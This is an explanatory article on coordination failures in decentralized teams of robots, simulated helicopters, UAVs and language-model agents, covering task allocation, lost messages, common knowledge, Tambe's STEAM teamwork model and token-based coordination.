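# Coordination failures in large robot teams and in teams of AI agents

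## How a team without a central controller shares out its work

A decentralized team is a group of agents that decide among themselves who does what, without a single controller that knows everything. An agent here is a robot, drone or computer program that chooses its own actions. Roboticists have studied such teams since the early 1990s, in jobs such as foraging, robot soccer and tracking moving targets. More recently, software developers have begun running teams of programs built on large language models. Any such team has to divide up its work, a process called task allocation. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) phrase the problem as "which robot should execute which task?"

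Task allocation fails in a few ways that recur across very different machines, and a small example can show the basic ones. Four drones, A, B, C and D, have to search six places, numbered 1 to 6, for a missing hiker. Each drone can search one place at a time. The drones communicate by radio, and sometimes a message is lost without the sender knowing.

### Three ways to share out six places

In the most direct method, every drone sends a controller a score for every place, and the controller picks the assignment with the highest total. Gerkey and Matarić define the score, or utility, as the expected quality of the work minus its expected cost, with a floor of zero. A thorough search with a quality of 20 and a battery cost of 10 therefore scores the same as a sketchier one with a quality of 15 and a cost of 5. With four drones and six places, the controller needs 24 scores, and there are 360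 ways to send each drone to a different place. The Hungarian method, a standard technique from operations research, finds the best assignment without trying them all. In Gerkey and Matarić's test on a 700 MHz Pentium III, it assigned 300 robots to 300 tasks in less than a second.

Assigning the two remaining places is hard because the number of possible schedules grows exponentially once robots can make second trips. Gerkey and Matarić suggest assigning the first batch optimally, then handing out the remaining tasks as robots become free. In the worst case, this shortcut achieves a third of the best possible total.

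Zitouni's *Towards a formal analysis of the multi-robot task allocation problem* points out that messages can overwhelm a central controller, and that the team fails if the controller does. Decentralized methods are more robust but don't guarantee the quality of the result. Gerkey and Matarić would still choose a central calculation for teams of up to roughly 200 robots, so it is enough for four drones in good radio contact. The reasons to do without a controller are poor communication links, large teams and the risk that the controller breaks.

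Drones can also share out work by auction. One announces a place, the others bid based on their own scores, and the best bid wins, though bidding rules vary a good deal. The winner is then committed to doing the task, and other agents may rely on that commitment. A bidder needs to know only its own position, battery and commitments, and the auctioneer needs only the bids. With n robots and n tasks, a controller needs n² messages to collect the scores, while an auction usually needs far fewer.

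The remaining method uses tokens or locks. A token is a message that stands for a task, and only its current holder may act on it. A drone that has no use for the token for place 5 passes it on, following the team's routing rule, and doesn't need to know anything about the other five drones. A lock is a mark that reserves a task for one agent until that agent removes it. Locks require a record that every drone can read and change, which is hard to maintain over an unreliable radio link.

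Robot soccer teams often use a hybrid in which each player broadcasts its scores and then, about ten times a second, runs the calculation a central controller would do. This works as long as every player has the same set of scores.

### One missing message

Suppose the drones use the soccer method and C's latest scores fail to reach B. Using old scores, B calculates that it should go to place 3 and C to place 2. C calculates that it should go to place 3 itself and B to place 2, so both fly to place 3. This is a duplicate commitment, in which two or more agents commit to a task that needs only one. Place 2 becomes an orphaned task, one that the team believes is taken but that no working agent is doing, because B and C each expect the other to go there.

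A similar problem arises in auctions. When A auctions place 5, B makes the best bid and A sends B the award. B should acknowledge it, but A receives no reply. Two different sequences of events could explain this, and A has to act without knowing which one happened.

| What happened | If A searches place 5 itself | If A does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The award never reached B | One drone searches place 5 | Nobody searches it: orphaned task |
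| B got the award, but its reply vanished | Two drones search it: duplicate commitment | One drone searches place 5 |

In *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*, Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2020) compared six auction methods in simulation and also flew real quadrotors. If the auctioneer received no acknowledgement from the winning robot, it went to the place itself, so a lost acknowledgement meant two visits. Many of the auctions did about equally well over a perfect link, but their performance declined in different ways as the link got worse. Repeating the list of winners in later rounds was an easy improvement.

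A can safely resend the award until B answers if B is still flying and ignores repeats. But if B has crashed, it will never reply, and at some point A must either give place 5 to another drone, which risks duplication, or leave it, which risks loss. Extra acknowledgements don't remove the doubt, because if A confirms B's acknowledgement, A cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived.

When messages can be lost, no number of confirmations can guarantee that two parties will act together. Halpern and Moses (1990) present a proof in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, using the example of two generals who win only if they attack together and can communicate only through a messenger who may never arrive. Suppose some plans guarantee a joint attack, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether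 it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, so a plan with fewer messages would work, which contradicts the assumption. A plan with no messages also fails, because the second general would never have heard of the attack.

Halpern and Moses trace this to what each side knows about the other. Each delivered message adds at most one layer of knowledge. First B knows the plan, then A knows that B knows it, then B knows that A knows that. The two sides are guaranteed to attack together only if every layer holds at once, a condition Halpern and Moses call common knowledge.

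Randomness helps the parties coordinate, but the risk of disagreement falls slowly as they exchange more rounds of messages. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) return to a version of the problem in which the parties may flip coins and accept a small chance of disagreeing. One party draws a secret number between 1 and R, the number of message rounds, and includes it in its messages. Each party also counts how many layers of knowledge it has reached. The two can disagree only if the secret number matches one particular layer, so the chance of disagreement is 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method does better in the worst case, so getting the risk down to one in a thousand takes a thousand rounds.

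The worst case assumes an opponent who chooses which messages are lost, and ordinary radio interference is less damaging. The drones are also better off than the generals because searching a place twice only uses some battery, whereas a general who attacks alone loses the battle. The drones cannot remove the doubt, but their designers can choose which mistake to risk.

Teams commonly use a lease, which is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. They can also use a heartbeat, a regular message that shows an agent is still working. If B sends no renewal or heartbeat for long enough, its claim on place 5 lapses and C takes over. The task is then delayed instead of abandoned, but if B was still working and only its radio had failed, B and C both do the task.

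*The performance Impact of Communication Failure in BlocksWorld for Teams*, a master's thesis by van den Oever, describes teams with no such precautions. Teams of three, five or eight simulated agents had to fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. In one team, agents announced which block they were going for, set off at once and gave way if a conflict emerged. In another, they first waited for permission from every teammate. When all messages arrived, about 99% of runs succeeded, and both teams finished in about 30 seconds on average, compared with 77 seconds for a single agent. When messages could go missing, the team that set off at once succeeded in 56 of 4,231 runs, and the team that waited for permission succeeded in 1 of 4,212.

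The thesis describes how this can happen. If a claim is lost, two agents may fetch the same block and leave another block in the sequence where it is. If a permission is lost, the agent that asked for it waits forever. Two simpler teams, whose agents shared news but did not negotiate, were slower when the radio worked but still completed a little over half of their runs when it did not.

Van den Oever's experiment is better evidence of how such teams get stuck than of how often a team with ordinary precautions would. It deliberately left out retries and timeouts, and counted any run over 110 seconds as a failure. Losing 5% of messages also did as much harm as losing all of them, which the thesis does not fully explain.

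### Waiting, queuing and reshuffling

Some failures can happen even when every message arrives. Suppose the drones use locks, and places 5 and 6 lie in one narrow valley, so that a drone must reserve both before it flies in. B reserves place 5 while C reserves place 6, and each waits for the other to release its place. This is a deadlock, in which agents wait for one another and none can proceed. Van den Oever ran into a similar problem while designing the block-fetching teams. Only one agent fits in the delivery room at a time. An agent that knew of no more work would stand idle there until the next delivery, blocking the teammates who were trying to deliver. Adding one rule, that idle agents step outside, fixed the problem.

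Contention, the slowdown that occurs when many agents need the same resource at once, is milder and harder to spot. Suppose the drones keep their claims on one shared list, and a drone must lock the whole list to change a line. Four drones that finish together would form a short queue, but 400 could spend much of their flying time waiting. A controller can become overloaded in the same way, since it collects 24 scores from this team but would collect 40,000 from 200 drones with 200 places to search.

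Suppose drones A, B, C and D are flying to places 1, 2, 3 and 4. B's battery runs low and it turns back. C is nearest to place 2, so it takes that and drops place 3. D then takes place 3 and drops place 4, and A takes place 4 and drops place 1. This is a cascading reallocation, in which one change of assignment forces a chain of others. Every drone has changed course and one place still has no drone, just as if the others had kept going and left place 2 for later.

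If the scores keep shifting, the drones may keep turning round in mid-air. Repeated reassignment that uses up effort without finishing tasks is called churn. Gerkey and Matarić mention a robot soccer team whose designers tried to limit role-swapping by allowing a swap only when both players would benefit. Forbidding reassignment can also lead to poor results. When tasks arrive one at a time and no robot may switch, even the best rule can end up with a third of the ideal total score. A team that may reassign everyone can recompute the best allocation each time a task arrives, but it is also exposed to cascades of reassignment.

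### What "emergent" means here

Every drone in these examples followed its rules. A searched place 5 because it was following its instructions for a missing reply, and B and C each reserved a place that was free. Each drone's log looks correct by itself, so someone has to compare the logs to find the fault.

Engineers often describe such failures as emergent. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, uses the word for behaviour of a complex system that is not easily predictable from the behaviour of its components. The computer scientist John Rushby is warier. In the slides *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby asks whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected and answers "probably the latter", while allowing that it may be useful to treat them as a kind of their own. The modest sense is enough here: every agent follows its rules, yet the team fails. Nothing about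 that is mysterious, and each of the drones' failures has a short explanation. (Roboticists also use "emergent" for teams that cooperate successfully without any explicit negotiation, which is a different matter.)

### Teams of language-model agents

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop with tools. Ordinary software sends the model its instructions and a record of the work so far. If the model's output is a request to open a file, run a command or search the web, the software carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This continues until the job is finished or time runs out. One model can serve many loops at once, so an operator can start a thousand agents as easily as one, each with its own record and perhaps its own assignment. Sometimes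 one agent is a planner, which divides the work and assigns it to others.

The copies run the same model but don't share a memory. One copy learns what another has found out only through a message or something both can read, such as a folder of files, a code repository (which stores every version of a program's source code) or a message board. A shared record has an advantage over a patchy radio. Halpern and Moses note that when processors share one memory, and what they know is just what that memory contains, the layers of knowledge collapse into one, so whatever any of them knows is common knowledge. A lock in a shared file comes close to this, provided that each agent checks the file at the moment it acts. An agent that read the file ten minutes ago is relying on a private copy of it, and can be as wrong about who holds which task as B was about place 2.

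## Simulated helicopter teams that lost track of their own orders

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Southern California wrote programs to pilot helicopters in a military training simulator. Each program had its own copy of the plan and learned what the others were doing only by radio or by watching them. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), by the computer scientist Milind Tambe, lists nine ways the teams broke down and describes a general remedy.

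In a typical mission, a company of up to eight attack helicopters gets its orders from a commander, flies to a holding point and stops. One or two scouts go ahead to check the position the company will attack from. Once they report back, the rest come forward, fight from behind cover, regroup and fly home.

Each simulated pilot picked its actions from a tree of plans, with "execute the mission" at the top and steps such as hiding or shooting lower down. The tree covered only that pilot's own activities, and the developers wrote separate coordination rules by hand, such as one that made a scout report to the helicopters waiting behind it. This approach worked for two or three pilots facing a few enemies. As the teams grew and human pilots set harder missions, they failed repeatedly in demonstrations and exercises during 1995 and 1996.

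### Nine failures

Tambe lists the failures roughly in the order they occurred. The causes given here are inferred from Tambe's account of how each failure was fixed.

| What happened | Why |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, abandoning the company | It had no rule for telling the others that the fight was over |
| A lone scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited forever for its report | Only the scout's message could end the wait |
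| One pilot processed its orders early and flew off while the others were still at base | It did not check that they were ready |
| Only a scout reached the holding point. It scouted anyway, then waited forever for the others to advance | Its plan took no account of their loss |
| The orders named no scout, and the company waited forever at the holding point | Nobody checked that someone had the job |
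| The commander sent instructions while some members were busy. They lost the instructions and could not choose what to do | The commander did not wait for them to confirm |
| One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle that the company was evading, and the company planned a needless detour | The pilot did not report the kill |
| Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company did not conclude that its mission was over | The pilots did not combine what each knew about its own supply |
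| Two companies shared radio channels, and interference destroyed a commander's first message. Its company hung indefinitely | The commander did not repeat the message |

After the scout crashed, no one took over the scouting, because the company still believed that someone was doing it. The scouting also went undone when the orders named no scout.

Tambe attributes these failures to the pilots' plan trees, which did not show which activities belonged to the team or who else was taking part. Waiting while a scout looks ahead is a joint activity with two roles, but the trees of the pilots at the holding point represented it only as waiting, so those pilots could not work out that a crash had made the wait pointless.

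The developers first tried adding a new rule for each failure. They could write each one only after seeing the failure in a run, and larger missions kept producing new failures. The rules were also of little use in other domains. Tambe estimates that covering the attack mission's 17 team activities this way would have taken 51 rules, because each activity would need one rule for proposing it, one for agreeing to it and one for announcing its end. If the pilots also had to judge whether a message was worth sending, each rule could need a separate version for every combination of circumstances. With three relevant quantities, each low, medium or high, the total could reach 1,377.

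### The duty to tell the others

Tambe instead gave every pilot a general model of teamwork, based on the theory of joint intentions. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) sets out this theory in formal logic. Its main example is a convoy of two cars, in which A leads until B knows the way home.

Suppose each driver intends only to play their part as long as the other does. If A realizes that A doesn't know where B lives, nothing stops A from speeding away. If B recognizes a street, B may pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if neither happens, the arrangement is fragile because each driver can suspect the other. B might take an ordinary turn as a sign that A has given up, and make other plans for getting home.

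A team differs from a single agent because its members learn things at different times. A single agent keeps its goal until it believes that the goal is achieved or impossible. If one team member alone discovers that the goal is impossible, that member has to give it up, but the team as a whole doesn't yet know enough to do so. Members also can't be free to leave as soon as they become unsure of one another, since any doubt would then dissolve the team.

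Levesque and colleagues' solution is a joint commitment with three conditions:

- The members believe that the goal has not yet been achieved.
- They all want it achieved, and know this about one another.
- Until they all know that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, each member is either still pursuing it or has privately learned that it is over and is trying to let the others know.

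These beliefs have to be mutual, with the same endless layers as common knowledge. A member who learns that the goal is finished can stop working towards it, but then has the new goal of telling the team. The others can keep working despite their doubts because someone will tell them if their effort has become pointless.

### Starting, ending and repairing a team plan

Tambe's system, STEAM, consists of 283 general rules that work alongside a pilot's knowledge of flying and fighting. It marks some plans in the tree as team plans and records who takes part in them. Each pilot keeps its own copy of the team's mutual beliefs and may change it only as part of a team plan.

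To start a team plan, the leader broadcasts a request. The others confirm in turn, and the plan begins once everyone has confirmed. If this takes too long, the leader repeats the request. A pilot that processes its orders early therefore has to wait for the rest, and a commander finds out when a message was lost because teammates were busy or the radio channel was bad.

No pilot may end a team plan without telling the others. A pilot that sees an enemy tank on the route broadcasts that the flight plan is over, that the company must evade a tank, and where the tank is. A commander must announce that the fight is over before flying home, and a pilot that destroys an enemy vehicle must report it so that the company can drop its detour.

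STEAM also requires a description of how the plan depends on each member. Some plans require every role, as when the company waits for scouts. Others can continue while any member can still act, so a fight ends only when everyone is out of ammunition. A role can also depend on another role, as when helicopters flying in formation all depend on the leader.

If the lead helicopter crashes, the survivors form a new team plan to repair the old one. Each works out which members have the right abilities to take over, excluding any whose current job is essential. A suitable candidate then announces that it is taking the role and drops any conflicting duties. For example, when the orders name no scout, the leader of a capable subgroup can volunteer that group. If nobody can fill an essential role, as when the only scout crashes or a scout is the only survivor, the mission still fails, but STEAM has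 the company return home instead of continuing to wait.

### When a message is worth sending

Announcing everything would flood the radio and could reveal the team's position to an enemy. STEAM therefore compares the drawbacks of sending a message with the likely harm from not sending it.

Suppose a pilot learns that a team plan has ended. Let *p* be the chance that some teammates don't already know, *M* the cost to the team if they carry on regardless, and *C* the cost of telling them. If finishing the plan is worth *B*, a message leaves the team with *B − C*, while silence leaves it with *B − pM* on average. The pilot should speak if

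*p × M > C*.

The figures below are invented, with a message costing 2 units.

| News | Chance that someone doesn't know (*p*) | Cost of confusion (*M*) | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team has passed a waypoint in clear weather | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | Stay silent |
| The team has passed a waypoint in fog | 60% | 10 | 6 | Send |
| There is an enemy tank on the route | 10% | 100 | 10 | Send |

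Teammates can probably see the tank for themselves, but the message is still worthwhile because a misunderstanding would be so costly.

Sometimes a pilot is unsure whether the news ends the plan. A distant vehicle may be harmless, and a false alarm would waste the team's time. If *q* is the chance that the threat is real and *N* is the nuisance of a false alarm, the pilot should call off the plan only if *q × p × M > C + (1 − q) × N*. With *q* at 30%, *p* at 50%, *M* at 100 and *N* at 20, the two sides come to 15 and 16, so the pilot should not call it off. STEAM also lets the pilot send a weaker message that the plan is under threat, which brings less benefit but causes no nuisance.

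In practice STEAM used only low, medium and high values, not exact numbers. The designers supplied the costs, and STEAM estimated *p* by assuming that teammates in the same place see the same things, which can be wrong. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011) describes three simulated helicopters that were supposed to react on reaching a waypoint. One missed the waypoint because of a sensor fault, so it flew on towards the enemy with the scout while its partner landed as planned.

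Rough estimates of the costs and benefits may be good enough, though. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule in simulated search and rescue. Under this rule, an agent sends a message only if the message's value to the team exceeds the cost of delivery. The rule kept its advantage in most tests even when the estimated values were typically wrong by a factor of seven. In teams that included planners built on small language models, it used 3.2 to 3.5 times fewer radio resources than regular updates.

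### How well it worked

Tambe applied STEAM to the attack helicopters, to transport missions with up to 16 pilots, and to simulated soccer teams of 11. The transport pilots reused all 283 rules with no new coordination rules, and the soccer players used 110. STEAM's helicopter teams took part in about ten military exercises, where expert pilots rated them favourably. In benchmark runs, almost all the old failures disappeared, including the nine in the list. Tambe doesn't give failure rates before and after the change, so it is hard to say how large the improvement was.

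Tambe compared STEAM with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" one that sent messages only when staying silent would do serious harm. Teams of four attack helicopters flew under six sets of conditions, which varied in visibility, radio access and the penalty for sending messages. STEAM and the cautious team completed the mission every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six attack helicopters, the cautious team could no longer run in real time on the one computer available. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle even in normal conditions. It completed one transport mission with only one or two messages, but failed when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

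The developers also tested STEAM in soccer, where they could switch off communication and count goals. In Tambe, Kaminka and colleagues' *Two Fielded Teams and Two Experts*, the 1997 team beat one opponent by an average of 3.27 goals with STEAM's messages and 1.73 without them. It lost to a stronger opponent by an average of 3.38 goals with messages and 4.36 without. The 1998 team gained no statistically significant advantage from messages. Its players could locate themselves and the ball much more precisely, so they relied less on messages from teammates. This fits the decision rule, under which a message has little value when *p* is close to zero.

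STEAM's choices are still some way from ideal. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) modelled an escort helicopter that destroys an enemy radar and must decide whether to tell a transport, which can then stop flying slowly near the ground. They varied the penalty for sending a message and the chance that the transport would notice the radar's destruction for itself. Compared with the best decision the escort could make at that moment, STEAM lost an average of 0.063 or 0.083 units of reward, depending on how large a penalty its designers assumed for confusion. Always telling the transport lost 0.161, and never telling it lost 0.160.

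STEAM tended to send too many messages when each one carried a high penalty and the transport was unlikely to notice the explosion. It made the same choice throughout the mission, whereas a better rule would consider how far the transport still had to fly. In some cases, the best overall plan was to wait one step and send a message only if the transport was still flying low. Finding that plan took a computer more than 150 minutes, while finding the best immediate decision took under five seconds and STEAM's rule needs only one comparison.

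### What the method assumes

Joint intentions work only if team members can eventually reach mutual belief, and Levesque and colleagues assume that they can. Halpern and Moses proved that mutual belief is impossible to reach when messages may be lost. In STEAM, the leader can repeat a request until everyone answers, but Tambe leaves the general problem open.

A lost announcement is especially troublesome because teammates take silence to mean the plan is still on. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of failures from the helicopter simulator and robot soccer, and the agents involved did not notice that anything was wrong in any of them. In one, an attacker missed the scout's call to advance and stayed behind indefinitely. Human observers usually spotted such failures quickly from how the helicopters moved, which led Kaminka and Tambe to build monitors that compare teammates' apparent plans.

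The pilots also shared a library of plans. An announcement that the flight plan is over is useful only if every listener has the same flight plan and knows what should follow it. Under STEAM, if pilots disagree about what to do next, the leader chooses and the others comply without negotiation.

Members also have to be honest and committed to the team's goal. Levesque and colleagues' theory defines a commitment but gives no way to tell whether someone is sincere. An agent may also fail to do what it promised without intending to deceive. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents that write code together, found that they often broke commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing.

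Finally, the teams were small. To start a plan, the leader must send a request and every other member must confirm it, so a team of 16 needs at least 16 broadcasts per plan unless STEAM calculates that the team can skip the exchange. A team of 200 would need 200, and one silent member could hold up all the others.

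## Token passing in teams of hundreds of simulated UAVs

STEAM's rule for when to send a message is also hard to apply in large teams, because it depends on knowing fairly accurately what teammates are doing. Xu (2007) points out in the University of Pittsburgh dissertation *Token-Based Approach for Scalable Team Coordination* that no drone in a very large team can keep that knowledge up to date.

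Between 2003 and 2007, Yang Xu, Paul Scerri, Katia Sycara and colleagues in Pittsburgh developed a method that needs much less shared knowledge, in which only a small subteam has to know about each plan. The wider team shares out tasks, information and the right to use resources, such as blocks of airspace, by passing a token for each from agent to agent.

One intended use was a fleet of wide area search munitions, which are part UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone) and part munition. In *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions* (2004), Scerri, Liao and colleagues chose an organization without ranks because members would frequently leave the team. They simulated 200 munitions that found and destroyed ground targets in support of a manned aircraft.

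Each agent has a proxy, a software module that coordinates with the other agents' proxies on its behalf. Scerri's group called its proxies Machinetta. Their code isn't specific to flying or firefighting, so developers can reuse it. In *Scaling Teamwork to Very Large Teams* (2004), Scerri, Xu and colleagues used the same proxies in two domains, with teams at least ten times larger than any previously published.

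### What a drone does when a token arrives

The proxies divide tasks using the LA-DCOP method, which Scerri, Farinelli and colleagues (2005) present in *Allocating Tasks in Extreme Teams*. DCOP stands for "distributed constraint optimization problem", in which each agent makes its own choices and the team looks for the combination with the best total that breaks no rules. LA-DCOP finds a good combination, though not necessarily the best, so that the agents can send few messages.

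A task token carries a description of the task, a list of the agents it has visited and a threshold, which is the least capability an agent needs to accept it. When a token arrives, the drone goes through these steps:

1. It compares its own capability for the task, a number from 0 to 1, with the threshold.
2. If its capability is too low, it adds itself to the list, lowers the threshold slightly and passes the token on.
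3. If its capability is high enough, it keeps the token and is now committed to the task.
4. If it now has more tasks than it can handle, it keeps the combination with the highest total capability and passes on the rest.

Suppose a drone can handle two tasks and already holds two, for which its capabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. It receives a token for a third task with a threshold of 0.6. Its capability for this task is 0.7, which is above the threshold, so it accepts the token. It is then over capacity and sheds the task for which its capability is 0.5. If the threshold had been 0.8, the drone would have passed the new token on, perhaps with the threshold lowered to 0.78.

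A high starting threshold produces a better match but a longer search. If the threshold drops at each refusal, a task that no UAV can do well eventually goes to one that can do it adequately.

When a drone drops a task, the drone that accepts it may have to drop one of its own, which can set off a cascade. The cascade must end if capabilities stay fixed. A drone swaps tasks only when this raises its own total, and the swap leaves every other drone's total unchanged, so the team's total rises with each swap and cannot rise forever. But a drone's capability may depend on its position and change as it moves. The cascade is then no longer guaranteed to end, and the same task can change hands repeatedly.

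Tokens for airspace and other resources differ slightly in that their threshold rises slowly while an agent holds them, until the agent's need no longer justifies keeping them. A drone that has finished with a region therefore gives it up without being asked. This resembles a lease, except that the token moves on only if its holder is still working and can send it.

### Tasks that must start together

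Some tasks are useless unless others happen at the same time. One of Xu's examples is a fire that needs a driver, a firefighter and someone to search for victims. With ordinary tokens, the driver might accept first and sit in the truck while the firefighter's token was still passing between team members. If several fires broke out, each could tie up part of a crew without any of them getting a full crew.

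For a group of tasks that must be done together, LA-DCOP first sends out potential tokens. An agent that accepts one promises to do that task if agents also accept all the others in the group, and carries on with other work in the meantime. One agent collects the acceptances. Once every task in the group has been accepted, that agent tells the chosen agents to start and releases any extras. Several potential tokens can circulate for the same task, which speeds up the search but requires more messages and leaves more agents on standby.

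The group now depends on the agent that collects the acceptances. If that agent crashes or its message to start is lost, the others keep waiting unless a further rule tells them to give up. *Communication-Aware Local Search for DCOPs* describes a similar deadlock in other methods for the same kind of problem. When a message is lost, its sender doesn't know and waits for the neighbour's next message, while the neighbour is still waiting for the lost one. Agents using LA-DCOP don't move forward in step like this, so ordinary task tokens avoid the deadlock, but potential tokens still require some waiting.

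### Choosing where to send a token

An agent can send tokens to only a few neighbours, typically about four. The links form a small-world network, in which a short chain of links connects any two agents. One of Xu's networks was a grid with 8% of its links randomly changed.

An agent with few neighbours receives more tokens from each, so it can learn more about the agents beyond them. If a neighbour passes on news about Pittsburgh, agents beyond that neighbour are probably interested in Pittsburgh, so the agent should send related tokens to that neighbour. If a neighbour passes on a task token, the agent should send similar tasks elsewhere, because every agent on the token's list has refused the task.

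In Xu's worked example, an agent has five neighbours, *a* to *e*, and starts by giving them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 of being the best place to send a token. The agent multiplies *b*'s probability by 1.2 because a related token once came from *b*, and *c*'s by 0.4 because another related token came from *c*. It lowers *e*'s almost to zero because the current token has already visited *e*. The agent then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which gives 0.12, 0.56, 0.09, 0.23 and nearly zero, and the token goes to *b*.

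These guesses don't have to be very good. Suppose each pass takes a token one link closer to its destination with probability *p* and one link further away otherwise. On average, each pass moves the token 2*p* − 1 links closer, so a token that starts *d* links away needs about *d*/(2*p* − 1) passes. From 20 links away, it needs about 333 passes if agents guess correctly 53% of the time, 111 at 59% and 48 at 71%. Xu found the same pattern in a simulated lattice of 800,000 agents, where the number of messages fell steeply once the guesses were slightly better than chance.

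Some deliveries take much longer than the average. In Xu's calculations for a network with a few highly connected hubs, a token passed at random has a 17% chance of not arriving within 1,000 passes. With better guesses near the destination, that chance falls to 7% after only 100 passes.

### Four hundred drones and fifty plans

*An Integrated Token-Based Algorithm for Scalable Coordination* (2005), by Xu, Scerri and colleagues, reports the most detailed test of the whole system. They simulated 400 drones, each with about four neighbours, searching a hostile area. The drones picked up 200 pieces of information, which they passed to one another as tokens. Each of the 50 possible plans had four conditions to meet before it could begin, and then four tasks to assign.

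The area had 50 regions of airspace with three tokens each, so at most three drones could enter a region at once. To accept a task, a drone had to be close to the right region and hold one of that region's tokens. The team earned 10 points each time it completed all four tasks of a plan, up to a maximum of 500.

Xu and colleagues ran each version of the system 100 times. Agents that learned from every kind of token earned almost twice as many points as agents that passed tokens at random, and needed fewer messages to reach the same score. Learning from only one kind of token helped less. Knowing who was starting plans was most useful early in a run, and knowing where task tokens had been was most useful later.

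The same paper varied team size from 200 to 800 drones. The number of messages per drone stayed roughly constant, and teams of 800 that learned from tokens used fewer messages per drone than teams of 200 that did not. This keeps individual drones from being overloaded. But Xu and colleagues kept the other conditions the same, so a team four times as large sent about four times as many messages in total to earn the same points. A token in a larger team has more agents to search through.

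Xu's dissertation also used 100 agents to compare tokens with an auction run by one central auctioneer. When there were many tasks, the auction earned more, but tokens earned over half as much with about a tenth of the messages. The auction's advantage shrank as the agents became more specialized, because fewer of them could bid for each task.

All these tests used abstract simulators. In Xu's, for example, all agents move at the same speed, and the team receives its reward as soon as the right agent is in the right place with the right resource. The tests are good evidence of how far tokens travel and how many messages they need, but much weaker evidence of what happens when drones or radios fail.

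### When two subteams make the same plan

Any agent that sees the conditions for a plan may start it without asking the whole team. This is fast, but two agents may each hear a fire alarm, see smoke and start separate plans to fight the same fire. Both plans then send out task tokens. The effort is duplicated even though every token is unique and handled correctly, because the team committed to both plans before any token moved.

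Each plan has its own subteam, made up of the agents doing its tasks and their neighbours in the network. With four tasks and four neighbours per agent, a subteam has at most 20 agents, all of whom must keep track of the plan's state. If two plans conflict, an agent that belongs to both subteams can see the conflict and must tell the others, under the same duty that joint intentions placed on Tambe's pilots. The team then drops all but one of the plans. If no agent belongs to both, neither subteam can find out about the other.

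The chance that two randomly chosen subteams share at least one member is

*P(overlap) = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)*,

where *n* is the number of agents in the team, *k* and *m* are the sizes of the subteams, and *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* agents from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible second subteams that avoid everyone in the first.

Two subteams of 20 in a team of 200 have about a 0.89 chance of sharing at least one member (Xu prints 0.88). The chance falls to about 0.34 in a team of 1,000 and about 0.04 in a team of 10,000. On average, they share two members in the team of 200 but only 0.4 in the team of 1,000.

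Each subteam would need about 46 members to keep the chance at 0.89 in a team of 1,000. The required size grows roughly with the square root of the team's size, so a team 100 times larger needs subteams about ten times larger, and every member must receive news about the plan. Because tokens let each agent ignore most of the team, agents can duplicate one another's work without noticing.

The formula is a rough guide because real subteams are not random. Two plans for the same fire will require the same skills in the same area, so their subteams should be more likely to share a member. Subteams also change as agents swap tasks, so two with no common member may gain one later. Xu therefore treats the formula as a lower bound.

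In Xu's experiments, teams detected duplicate plans much more often than the formula would suggest. The formula gives two subteams of 20 in a team of 500 a 57% chance of overlap, but the simulated teams of 500 caught between 92% and 98% of duplicate plans in three settings and almost 99% in the fourth. The settings loosely imitate real jobs, and the figures below are averages per run.

| Setting | Agents | Plans started | Duplicates | Duplicates never caught |
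|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV search | 100 | 44 | 14 | 0 |
| UAV search | 500 | 156 | 132 | 1.8 |
| Urban rescue | 100 | 158 | 141 | 0.1 |
| Urban rescue | 500 | 702 | 687 | 11 |
| Robot soccer | 100 | 149 | 131 | 0.3 |
| Robot soccer | 500 | 4,565 | 4,549 | 78 |
| Large general team | 100 | 55 | 17 | 0.7 |
| Large general team | 500 | 123 | 41 | 3.4 |

Xu concludes that the method is efficient, and the detection rates support that, but the number of duplicate plans is less reassuring. In the soccer setting, a team five times as large produced about 35 times as many duplicates, probably because information spread easily and many agents could meet the conditions for the same plan. Only about 16 of the 4,565 plans were not duplicates. The detection rate fell only from 99.7% to 98.3%, but the number of undetected duplicates rose from less than one per run to 78. Xu also doesn't report how long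 the other duplicates lasted before they were detected, so it is unclear how much work they wasted.

One remedy is for agents to start fewer duplicate plans. Xu mentions rules under which an agent starts a plan only with a certain probability, or only if it has particular local information. A rule that is too cautious could result in no agent starting a plan.

### Tokens that wander, vanish or multiply

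A task token is supposed to ensure that exactly one agent is responsible for the task. This can fail if the token is destroyed or duplicated, or even while the token still exists.

A wandering token still exists but keeps reaching agents that can't use it. The papers cover this problem most fully. Agents learn where to send tokens, rarely send one back to where it has been, and lower the threshold after each refusal. Xu also describes a limit on the number of passes. The limit makes sense for information, which has usually reached enough agents by then, but when a task token reaches it, no agent has accepted the task.

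In one of Xu's published procedures, an agent that receives a wandering token neither keeps it nor passes it on, and no step returns the task to the agent that created it. A program that followed this procedure literally would leave the task with no agent to do it, even if every drone and radio worked perfectly. In the comparison with auctions, Xu let task tokens travel until an agent accepted them, so a task could be late but would not disappear in this way.

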